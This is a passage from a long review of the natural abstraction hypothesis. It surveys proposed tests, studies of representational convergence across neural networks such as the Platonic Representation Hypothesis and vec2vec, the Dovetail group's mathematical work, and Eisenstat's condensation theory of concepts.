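Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Fluid simulators need a person to decide which summary statistics matter at each scale, and the theory might have chosen them automatically. The work produced no notable results. At the end of 2024 they were working on another image-generator project, which they said they might write about later.

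In his plan for 2023, John Wentworth still listed among the main open questions how to measure natural abstractions and how to detect them in trained systems. In his 2025 update, he reported no new experiment and described the search for the theory's next "foothold" as wide open. He sketched a convergence test, in which researchers would train networks of several designs on images or video of the physical world, work out how each one represents its input, and check whether the representations agree. But he had no theory of how the structure of an environment ends up inside a network, so it isn't yet clear what to look for.

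Wentworth prefers images to text for this work because pixels are easier to relate to physical objects than words are. Text is also less suited to testing convergence, because a language model learns from sentences that already describe the world in human concepts and could pick up those concepts by imitation, whether or not they are natural.

He defended the shortage of published tests much as he had defended his informal proofs, saying that he runs experiments to learn what is true, not to convince a critic. He also thought it was hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing when it tests the unsettled details of the theory. That is a fair reason to postpone a large study, but the small ones could still have been published with their methods and numbers. The originators have not published a figure for the mediation or redundancy error of any concept in their work on trained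 networks.

### Proposals from other people

In the comments on the 2021 announcement, Wentworth suggested simulating ordinary objects as collections of small elements and calculating how each element's final position depends on every starting position. If the hypothesis is right, the strongest patterns of dependence should correspond roughly to whole objects. A reader built a simple version with hundreds of particles, but the calculated values grew uncontrollably even for an arrangement that looked stable. Wentworth suspected microscopic chaos, the same obstacle that had stopped his own plan.

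Another commenter proposed using brain scans to compare human and machine concepts. Shinkareva and colleagues had shown in 2011 that scans can be used to compare concepts between people. They trained a classifier on the brain activity of all but one of their subjects as they read words for tools and dwellings. The classifier could then tell from the remaining person's brain activity whether that person was looking at a drawing of a tool or a dwelling, and it did so reliably for 8 of the 12 people. The commenter wanted to replace one of the brains with an AI system and see whether their concepts could be matched in the same way.

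The review *Natural Abstractions* proposes a preliminary test design but notes that it has a number of problems. Wentworth liked the design and said it was broadly similar to his MNIST checks.

A 2025 proposal was to search data for triples of variables that contain a stochastic natural latent. A researcher would estimate three conditional mutual informations for each triple. If all three are small enough, the theorem of August 2026 guarantees that a good deterministic natural latent also exists.

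A search of this kind needs to rule out trivial hits. Three unrelated coin tosses satisfy all the conditions perfectly because they have no shared information to explain, and three copies of the same measurement also satisfy them perfectly. The observables must share substantial information, and they should differ enough that their agreement is worth explaining.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) comes close to the tool that Wentworth wanted. Its method recovers high-level causal variables from low-level measurements without an expert proposing them first, and a proof shows that it works under certain assumptions. In a small neural network trained on a divisibility task, one recovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the network might be using. Two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32 on a related measure, while the negative controls scored at most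 0.14.

The low scores are hard to interpret because the network may have solved the task another way, for instance with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. The scores measure agreement with concepts the researchers had in mind, so they don't test whether the factors are natural latents. But the experiment shows that a modest version of the thermometer is feasible for a small network.

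### Could anything refute the hypothesis?

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (November 2024), Alfred Harwood raised the more basic problem of when two systems' failure to share abstractions would count against the hypothesis. Harwood, who later helped find the error in the resampling proof, expected defenders of the hypothesis to explain away nearly every case.

A defender of the hypothesis can attribute some differences in concepts to differences in sensors, surroundings or brain capacity. If one system sees through a colour camera and another through a black-and-white one, only the first may have a concept of blue. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. A tarantula would have no concept of Bulgaria even after being exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history, because its brain is too small.

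To isolate the role of goals, Harwood invented a game on a 6 × 6 board of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner 4 × 4 square. Both see the whole board and must use a short program, so neither can store a separate rule for every pixel. A will presumably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B the concepts "rim" and "middle".

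Harwood argued that if the hypothesis covers only systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes dangerously close to saying that identical systems have identical abstractions. He saw some ways to avoid this. Defenders of the hypothesis could name particular abstractions that systems share even when all of these factors differ. They could measure how different two systems' goals must be before their concepts diverge. Or they could claim only that the world has an objective set of abstractions, and then prove separately that an agent needs them to achieve its goals.

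Wentworth conceded less than Harwood expected. He agreed that the systems must share most of their environment, but said their senses can differ if they are capable enough to make up for it. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but came to use both concepts as their capabilities grew. He said the systems' goals and constraints can differ too, and that a lack of convergence between systems with different goals would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis.

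The hypothesis applies only if the systems' goals and training reward fairly general abilities and the systems actually acquire them. A weaker or more specialised agent may use only some of the natural abstractions. A very capable one could in principle do without them by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. An agent can also use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, and get things wrong. On Wentworth's account, reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient uses the natural abstractions.

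The pixel game is a poor counterexample to this version. If each pixel starts black or white at random, the pixels share no information, and the only natural latent over them is a constant. The concept "top half" comes from the scoring rule, not from anything in the board. A commenter added that if A and B played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

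But the game shows that an agent can depend on concepts that are not natural abstractions of its environment. That matters for alignment because "justice" may be such a concept, like "top half" and unlike "tree".

Sailors provide a more realistic case. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by picturing a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, and following its position against the stars. Modern sailors picture a map from above. A commenter on the 2021 announcement pointed out that each group finds the other's method very hard to follow, though both have the same kind of brain and want to cross the same sea. Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency harbour.

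Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether the information or the representation has to converge. A sailor can use either method to work out how far along the route the boat is, so the information may well be the same. But the representations clearly differ, and a person trying to read an AI's concepts would have to deal with its representation.

### What is left to predict

Wentworth's replies leave two predictions that could turn out false. One is that capable, general-purpose systems in the same environment arrive at the same abstractions even when their goals differ. Testing this requires a separate measure of capability, such as performance on a range of tasks chosen in advance. Otherwise a defender could dismiss any system that lacks the expected concepts as not capable enough.

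The other prediction is that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Wentworth says a mind may or may not have the concept of a tree, but there is no natural concept that is almost exactly "tree". A commenter doubted this, expecting concepts to shift gradually with small changes in a system's goals, senses or training.

Wentworth answered with a picture of points in six clumps. Different algorithms might find all six or merge them into three or two, and they will disagree slightly about where each clump ends. But they won't produce a continuous range of answers between six clumps and one.

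The theory only partly supports the prediction of discreteness. A natural latent is unique up to relabelling, but the mathematics does not rule out one mind using "hotter than 50 °C" and another using "hotter than 51 °C", or concepts that mix a gear's speed and temperature. If researchers found that capable systems routinely divide the same quantity at arbitrary and different points, that would count against the prediction but not against the theorems.

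### A test that could fail

A useful test has to address a question that existing theorems don't settle. For example, finding a redundant concept inside a good predictor would prove little, because a mediator determines anything redundant. But no theorem guarantees that an everyday human concept satisfies the mediation and redundancy conditions.

Take sixteen animal species, chosen in advance, with equal numbers of adult animals from each. The variables are:

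- **X1:** a photograph of an animal.
- **X2:** a recording of the same animal's call, made on another day in another place, so that the background gives nothing away.
- **Λ:** the name that people give to the species, which carries 4 bits.

The measures are the three errors Wentworth and Lorell use for a deterministic natural latent: H(Λ | X1), H(Λ | X2) and I(X1; X2 | Λ). "Species" passes if each is at most 0.2 bits. By the translation theorem, any other exact mediator between photographs and calls then leaves at most 0.4 of the 4 bits of "species" undetermined.

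Redundancy is the easier condition to check. A researcher can train one classifier to identify the species from a photograph and another to identify it from a call, then test both on new animals. Accuracy slightly above 98% is enough to show that a classifier's error is below 0.2 bits. Lower accuracy is less conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed.

A test of mediation would give a model one call and 64 photographs of animals of the same species, and ask it which animal made the call. If the species name accounts for everything that calls and photographs have in common, no model can do better than chance, and its average uncertainty will be at least log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If a model gets below 5.8 bits on new animals, the mediation error is above 0.2 bits and the species name fails the test. Always correctly ruling out nine of the 64 photographs would be enough. If no model gets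 below 5.8 bits, the species name passes for now, though a better model might still do so.

The outcome is uncertain. Cockerels and hens look and sound different, so within that species a call and a photograph share up to 1 bit of information about the animal's sex. If a call and a photograph each fully revealed sex in four of the sixteen species, with the sexes equally common, the mediation error would be at least 0.25 bits and the test would fail. Any natural latent would then have to include sex as well as species in those cases.

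One such failure would count only against "species" as a natural latent over calls and photographs. A fairer test of human-compatibility would use twenty common nouns for physical things, chosen by someone with no stake in the result, with the observables for each noun fixed before anyone collects data. If more than half failed, it would be hard to argue that the world's natural summaries are the concepts people use.

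## Do neural networks that agree with each other support the hypothesis?

Researchers have done many more experiments on a related question, whether separately trained neural networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways. This work goes back at least a decade. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper cites one strand of it, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, to support the idea that real networks share natural latents.

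*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the world that produces them is the real object.

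### Counting shared neighbours

A network represents each input as a vector, a list of numbers. One can't compare two networks' vectors directly, because the numbers mean different things and the lists may have different lengths. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which inputs each network places close together:

1. Run the same set of inputs through both networks.
2. For each input, list its 10 nearest neighbours in the first network, and do the same in the second.
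3. Count how many of the 10 are on both lists, and divide by 10.
4. Average the result over all the inputs.

A score of 1 means that the neighbours are always the same. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

The first comparison used 78 vision models and 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks also agreed more with each other than weaker models did. The sample is less diverse than it sounds, since 49 of the 78 models have the same architecture and training objective and differ only in their training images.

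The second comparison was between vision models and language models. The vision models received 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and the language models received the captions. Nobody knew which layers should match, so Huh and colleagues tried every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models.

The scores reached only 0.16, which is well above chance but means that a picture and its caption share, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

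### The argument from co-occurrence

They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also describe what the shared representation might be, using *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ].

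Suppose gulls appear in 2% of scenes, beaches in 1%, and both together in 0.5%. The pair is then 25 times as common as it would be by chance, and its PMI is 4.6 bits. The average PMI over all pairs is the ordinary mutual information.

The argument has four steps.

1. In contrastive training, a network learns to distinguish observations that occurred close together from random pairs. If the world is smooth enough, the best such network makes the similarity of two observations (the inner product of their vectors) equal to their PMI plus a constant.
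2. Assume that the world is a series of discrete events, and that each event has exactly one picture and one caption, which no other event shares.
3. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do captions. The PMI of two pictures therefore equals that of their captions.
4. So a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from captions end up with the same similarities, up to a constant.

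The argument depends mostly on step 2, which makes the event an exact natural latent over picture and caption, because either one determines the event, and they share no other information once the event is known. The argument therefore assumes that the kind of latent in question exists. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the step fails when a picture and a caption contain different information. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

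If two nearby observations have an exact natural latent, their PMI depends only on that latent. In the earlier table with two blocks of four equally likely pairs, the PMI is 1 bit for every pair inside a block and minus infinity for every other pair. A network whose similarities followed PMI would therefore treat all the values in a block alike. A real network could only approximate these PMI values, since inner products are finite. But PMI is one of several candidates for what networks are converging to, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus.

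### Correcting for size

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two effects that raise the scores of large models:

- **Width.** Wider networks use more numbers per input. If there are few inputs by comparison, chance resemblances between unrelated networks add up to a substantial score on many measures.
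- **Depth.** Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to try, so the highest score is larger even if every match is accidental.

The correction shuffles the captions so they no longer match the pictures, then repeats the whole calculation, including the search over layers. It does this many times and sets a threshold c that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score T becomes (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c.

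They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how closely each measure followed language ability. *CKA* (centred kernel alignment) compares the similarities of all pairs of inputs, both near and far apart. *Procrustes distance* measures how well one set of vectors fits another after the best rotation.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, corrected |
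|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in overall arrangement largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours, the main measure in the 2024 paper, remained. Gröger and colleagues also found that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They proposed replacing the hypothesis with a weaker "Aristotelian" one, in which only local neighbourhoods converge.

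*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tested a global measure that ignores exact distances. It built each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted how many links two networks' trees shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, even after the correction, and the tree score closely tracked the neighbour score (rank correlation 0.968).

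They then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if the two networks disagreed about its length. A setting, τ, controls how strict this penalty is.

| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 6% | 6% |

Some decline is inevitable because a stricter setting can only lower the weights. The trend with model size also flattened, which is more informative. Networks seem to converge on which things are related, but much less on how closely they are related.

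### A thousand pictures are not many

Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a sports car may be the only other vehicle, in which case a vision model and a language model will pick the same picture even if they organise cars very differently. With millions of pictures, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 queries and enlarging the collection of possible neighbours to 15 million. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still thousands of times the chance level, but it means the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the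 size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

The score hardly changed as the collection grew if the list of neighbours always contained the nearest 1%. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but not on the finer arrangement within them. Similarly, with a million pictures, the trend with language ability vanished for the ten nearest neighbours but came back for the nearest 1%. The tree measure from You and colleagues is open to the same objection because it uses the original 1,024 pairs.

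Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. Recent models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not agree more with vision models, contrary to the earlier trend. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain language prediction.

These results weaken the Platonic hypothesis more than the natural abstraction hypothesis. A short caption doesn't specify a dog's pose, so the pose is not redundant between picture and caption, and the natural abstraction hypothesis gives no reason to expect a language model to recover it. But missing detail explains only part of the low agreement. Longer captions raised agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, where it leveled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Both kinds of model represent fine detail consistently but arrange it differently, which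 is the encoding problem the 2023 reviewers raised and which has now been measured.

### Translation without a dictionary

The most favourable evidence on encoding comes from text embedding models, which turn passages into vectors and give nearby vectors to passages with similar meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same passage embedded by both.

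They trained each translator on a million passages from one model and a different million from the other. The translator maps both kinds of vector into a shared space and back out again. Training pushes it to meet several conditions:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
- A vector that goes to the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
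- Passages that were similar before translation should stay similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues tested a translator by translating a passage's vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors (800 for tweets) belonged to the same passage. The table covers pairs of models built on different base networks. For these pairs, the nearest vector is almost never the correct match without translation.

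| Test | Correct matches, worst pair | Correct matches, best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia text, as in training | 82% | 100% |
| Tweets | 53% | 100% |
| Medical records | 1% | 60% |
| To or from CLIP, which learned from images and captions | 0% | 72% |

The method was unstable to train, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. Removing any one of the tested components reduced the correct matches to about zero. For one pair of models, correct matches fell from 92% with a million passages from each model to 1% with only 10,000 from one of them. The medical results are hard to interpret because errors on unfamiliar text could come from either the models or the translator.

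Even so, this is the best evidence that someone can find a translation between two networks with reasonable effort, which the theorems about natural latents don't guarantee. It doesn't show that the same is possible for very different minds, because all these models learned from human writing and do much the same task. The results are weakest for CLIP, the model whose training differed most.

### A perfect form of the hypothesis

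Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, set out a proof that, in a simple kind of network, convergence is complete. The network multiplies its input x by a series of matrices:

f(x) = M_out · W_D ⋯ W_1 · M_in · x.

Training adjusts the layers W_1 to W_D. The outer matrices M_in and M_out are fixed, invertible and different for each network. They represent the parts of a larger network that surround these layers. The theorem has four assumptions.

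- The correct answers are y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is random noise that is independent of x and affects every direction of the output.
- The two networks receive the same examples and answers, but in different coordinates. One receives Z_A·x and the other Z_B·x, where both matrices are invertible.
- Every layer is wide enough to carry all the independent directions that V uses.
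- Training finds a solution with the lowest possible error and, among those, the smallest average squared gradient.

The last assumption approximates stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. Because the steps have a finite size, SGD slightly favours solutions with small gradients.

Under these assumptions, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale, even if the networks have different depths, widths and starting weights.

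A small example shows why this is surprising and how the proof works. Suppose a network must reproduce two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each with a variance of 1, and the two target outputs are equally noisy. The hidden layer holds a·x1 and b·x2, and the output layer divides these by a and b. Every nonzero choice of a and b fits the data equally well. But if a = 1 and b = 10, the hidden layer exaggerates differences in x2, so inputs have different neighbours there than they would if a = b. Most of the best-fitting solutions therefore have hidden layers that don't match each other.

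The gradient breaks the tie. Its average square is proportional to

a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b²,

which is 4 when a = b = 1 and about 102 when a = 1 and b = 10. Training therefore prefers a = b = 1. Now suppose a second network receives x2 magnified ten times, and let a and b still be the multiples of the original x1 and x2 in its hidden layer. The expression becomes a² + b² + 50.5(1/a² + 1/b²), which is smallest when a and b are both about 2.7. The second hidden layer is simply an enlarged copy of the first.

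The general proof does the same with matrices. Inserting any invertible matrix T and its inverse between two layers leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the gradients. Requiring that the network fit the data and that no such insertion reduce the squared gradient determines the hidden layer up to rotation and scale. The coordinates Z_A and the outer matrices affect only the scale of the hidden layer.

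Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break the result:

- weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights
- training in infinitely small steps, which makes the result depend on the starting weights
- giving the two networks their answers in different coordinates
- training that stops at a poorer solution
- features that only one network can observe
- a limit on how sharply curved a solution SGD can reach

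Weight decay is a striking item, because Huh and colleagues had named it as a possible source of the simplicity that drives convergence.

The theorem therefore covers a model far from any network that people use, since it can compute only linear functions and its middle layers only rotate their input. "Different data" also means the same data in other coordinates, with no information lost, which is close to the one-picture-one-caption assumption. The networks converge because of how SGD selects among equally good solutions, which is not one of the three causes that Huh and colleagues suggested. The theorem would hold even in a world with no useful summaries.

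### Two literatures, one citation link

Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues, but Huh and colleagues don't cite Wentworth. Neither do Ziyin and Chuang or You and colleagues.

The Platonic hypothesis grew out of earlier experiments on neural networks. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image network to the later layers of another with a simple learned connection, and found that the combined network could still work well. That year, Li, Yosinski and others asked in *Convergent Learning* whether different networks learn the same representations. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks are alike. Huh and colleagues also mention convergent realism, the philosophical view that science is approaching the truth.

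So two groups arrived at similar ideas by different routes, which is mildly encouraging. It also means the machine-learning experiments were not designed to test natural latents, and none of those described above measures mediation or redundancy.

### Similar geometry is not a shared latent

Natural latents and the Platonic experiments use different standards for when two representations are the same. Two natural latents count as the same if each is a function of the other, however complicated the function. The experiments' neighbour score requires two networks to arrange inputs similarly, and Ziyin and Chuang's theorem guarantees an identical arrangement up to rotation and scale. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until its supporters specify which standard they mean. It also notes that two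 networks may match on one set of inputs and differ on others.

Neither kind of agreement implies the other. In the example with x1 and x2, the two networks match perfectly, but x1 and x2 are independent, so the only natural latent over them is a constant. Conversely, suppose two networks both store the temperature of a gas in one number and fill a hundred other numbers with unrelated details that differ between the networks. Anyone could read the temperature from either network, but the details would determine which inputs are neighbours, so the score would be close to chance.

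If a model given only pictures and a model given only captions agree about which scenes are neighbours, then something about each scene must be at least partly recoverable from the picture alone and from the caption alone. Broad categories such as "animal" or "building" are good candidates for these redundant variables. But the agreement doesn't show whether such categories explain everything that pictures and captions share, so it supports only redundancy, one of the two conditions for a natural latent.

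*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more philosophical objection that similar internal structures need not represent the same thing. A pattern that appears in a network in response to dogs, and sometimes wolves, might mean "dog" or "dog or wolf". Two networks could share the pattern because they learned the same misleading correlation. The natural response is to examine how each network uses the pattern, for instance by changing it and seeing how the predictions change.

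Architecture can also produce agreement without any learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a CKA score of 0.864 with each other, while trained ones scored 0.612. Width can inflate CKA, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but they show that a high score between similar networks is weak evidence that they learned the same abstractions. Architecture explains agreement between image and caption networks less well, because pixels and words have little in common for an untrained network to preserve.

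### The same internet

Many large models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, which may be why they agree. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this by training pairs of small networks, including image classifiers, image generators and language models, and controlling how many training examples each pair shared.

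They also varied the task while keeping the data fixed. They made 800,000 images, each containing a coloured shape and a digit. In one condition, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In another, both learned to name the shape, digit and colour. Networks were more similar when they shared more data or more of the task, and most similar when they shared more of both.

Shared training data is one cause of agreement, but it may not be the only one. Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis can point to comparisons between vision and language models, which learn from different kinds of data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) makes this argument but acknowledges that completely independent training data can't be obtained for today's large models, and that how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared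 structure in the world remains an open question.

The reply also doesn't remove human influence from the data. People choose what to photograph, usually put what interests them in the middle, and write the captions. A vision model and a language model could agree because both learned what humans pay attention to. Huh and colleagues raise a related worry, that researchers tend to build systems that resemble human intelligence and run well on the available hardware. Evidence for natural abstractions would have to come from agreement that remains after these influences are removed.

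### Agreement with people

Even if networks converge for the right reasons, they might converge on concepts that people lack. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that convergence among models does not imply that humans can interpret them. Agreement between networks therefore bears on convergence, one of the hypothesis's three parts, but leaves another, human-compatibility, open.

Colour provides one of the better replies. Huh and colleagues recorded which colours tend to appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used the colours' pointwise mutual information (PMI) to place them in a three-dimensional space. They made a similar map from a language model's representations of 20 colour words. Both maps looked roughly like the standard map of how people perceive colour. The pixel map uses no words, so its structure can't come from human vocabulary. But it comes from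 colour photographs, and manufacturers design colour cameras to suit human vision.

Another reply draws on the "Universal Representation Hypothesis" described in *Xeno-Interpretability*, which holds that features found in many independently trained networks are especially likely to match human neural responses. If so, a feature's presence in many networks would be a useful sign that people might understand it. But a feature that matches brain activity may not match a concept that someone could name and use.

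### An experiment to separate the explanations

A simulated world would remove the human influence and let researchers know the right answer in advance. Suppose it contains many objects, each with a front and a back. An object's type affects both sides, so either side reveals it. Each side also has a texture as conspicuous as the type but unrelated to the texture on the other side. Only the type is then a natural latent over front and back.

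Researchers would train networks with different architectures and objectives on separate sets of objects, using random camera angles and no human labels. They would then measure how well the networks agree on type and on texture, with untrained networks as a baseline. Repeating the experiment with overlapping training sets would show how much shared data adds to the agreement.

These explanations for agreement predict different results. If agreement comes mainly from architecture or the training method, networks should agree about textures roughly as much as about types. If it comes from shared training examples, it should be weak between networks trained on separate datasets and increase as the datasets overlap more. If general-purpose networks tend to learn natural latents, they should agree about types even when their training sets and objectives differ, and agree less about textures.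 Networks trained to reproduce every detail would be a poor test, because they have to represent textures too.

Finally, people who have never seen the objects could sort them into groups without instructions. If these people sorted by type while the networks agreed on something else, the networks would have converged on a concept other than the human one.

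## Who built on the work, and in what way

The research on representation convergence grew up without citing Wentworth, but other people did take up the hypothesis or its theorems. They did so in four ways:

- **Extending the mathematics:** proving, checking or repairing results within Wentworth's framework.
- **Building another theory:** attacking the same problem with different definitions.
- **Using the idea elsewhere:** applying it to another subject, such as learning in the brain.
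- **Citing it as motivation:** mentioning it as a reason to study something, without using its definitions or theorems.

### Dovetail and the theorems

Most outside work on the theorems was brief. Two of the 2023 reviewers wrote formal proofs, and forum users improved the Lean proof soon after its announcement in August 2026. Dovetail, a small research group in agent foundations, has worked on the subject for longer. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, and Alfred Harwood, who has a doctorate in physics, lead the group.

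Gillen and Harwood began a Dovetail project on natural latents mainly to get experience with the proofs. They had meant to try for the first bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell published a proof just before the project started. Gillen and Harwood worked through that proof instead, hoping to improve its bound, and after about 20 hours they found a flaw that invalidated it.

The group's money comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists Dovetail among 15 "opportunity seeds", which have budgets of up to £500,000 each. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (Dovetail, 2025) advertised ten-week places, some extendable to a year, in a team of roughly four to six people, with pay of £36,000 a year, pro rata. The work is purely mathematical, with no machine-learning experiments. Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture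 was only one of six suggested projects, which also included extending a theorem about information and control and reviewing the literature on utility and reward.

Dovetail also doesn't assume that the hypothesis is true. Its page *Convergence of abstractions* notes that people share concepts like "cat" and "pain" but disagree about whether a colour is blue or green, or how "freedom" applies to a case. The page leaves open how much choice we have over our abstractions, and whether people disagree because someone is mistaken or because they want different things. If the environment largely determines abstractions, that would be evidence that people can more easily describe their values to an AI and understand its reasoning. Harwood went further in his critique *Abstractions are not Natural*, which grew out of a conversation with Altair and others at an earlier fellowship.

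Robert Adragna, a Dovetail fellow, has been studying which natural latents an AI would learn. "Dog" may be a natural latent over a collection of dogs, but what any smaller group of those dogs has in common may be one too. With only 20 dogs, there are 1,048,555 groups of two or more. The translation theorem applies to every one of these latents that exists, and doesn't identify the few worth naming.

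### Condensation

The most developed alternative theory allows a latent over every such group and gives a way to decide which of these latents to include. Sam Eisenstat presented it in a 2025 conference paper, "Condensation: a theory of concepts". Abram Demski wrote the main informal account, *Condensation* (2025).

Condensation measures how much of a description one has to read to answer questions, whereas ordinary compression makes the description as short as possible, even if nobody can answer a simple question without unpacking the whole thing. Demski compares condensation to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched.

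Suppose questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations. If each subject's notebook explains them, a clerk who fetches both has to read the explanation twice. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged for both subjects, avoids this. Shared concepts therefore arise because visitors ask more than one question at a time. If they asked only one, a separate notebook for every question would be just as good.

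In the probabilistic version, the questions are variables X1, …, Xn, which Eisenstat calls "given variables", and the notebooks are latents. A latent Λ_S has a tag S, the set of given variables it helps to determine. Latents with the same tag count as one. The latents whose tags include Xi must together determine Xi exactly.

For a set of questions A, the *conditioned score* is

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents whose tags strictly contain S),

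where the sum runs over every tag S that shares at least one member with A. The conditioning is there because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the specific ones, so the specific ones needn't repeat their contents. The score can never be lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the answers. If it equals H(X_A) for every possible A, the condensation is *perfect*.

Jan Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary Condensation* (2026). A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then independently "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One can store each word whole, or store the topic once and add one bit per word. One can also give the topic the wrong tag, so that it serves only words 2 and 3 and word 1 has to be stored whole. The scores, in bits, are:

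| Questions about | Entropy of the answers | Each word whole | Topic tagged {1, 2, 3} | Topic tagged {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the correct tag gives the lowest possible score in every row. The topic is also an exact natural latent over the three words, because each word determines it and the words are independent given the topic.

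### Why two good condensations agree

Gillen and Daniel Chiang set out the main theorems, and compared them with the theory of natural latents, in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026). A condensation is perfect if and only if it meets two conditions, in addition to the rule about rebuilding:

- Any single given variable in a latent's tag determines that latent.
- The latents form a network in which each depends directly only on latents with larger tags.

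The first condition is a form of redundancy. The second is a form of mediation, because it makes the latents for X1 independent of those for X2, given the latents that serve both.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same variables, and one of Alice's latents, Λ, has the tag {1, 2}.

1. X1 alone determines Λ, and so does X2.
2. Bob can rebuild X1 from his latents that serve X1, and X2 from his latents that serve X2. Each of these two groups therefore determines Λ.
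3. In Bob's model, the two groups are independent given the latents they have in common.
4. Λ is redundant between the two groups, and the common latents mediate between them. A mediator determines anything redundant, so Bob's common latents determine Λ.

For a latent with a longer tag, one repeats the argument, adding one more given variable each time. Step 4 applies the central theorem about natural latents to Bob's latents instead of the observables.

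The guarantee covers a latent together with everything above it (all the latents with larger tags), and it can't be extended to single latents. In Kirchner's example, Alice might record word 1 as "first or second word of its topic", while Bob records it as "cat" or "saw". Both have a perfect score, since the score doesn't penalize Bob's extra information once he has read the topic. Alice's bit determines Bob's word only when combined with the topic.

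When the scores are imperfect, Eisenstat's general theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty. Some of the information in one of Alice's latents may be in neighbouring latents in Bob's model, so the theorem allows a somewhat larger set of Bob's latents. The bound is looser the more Bob's latents violate the independence conditions.

### How the assumptions differ

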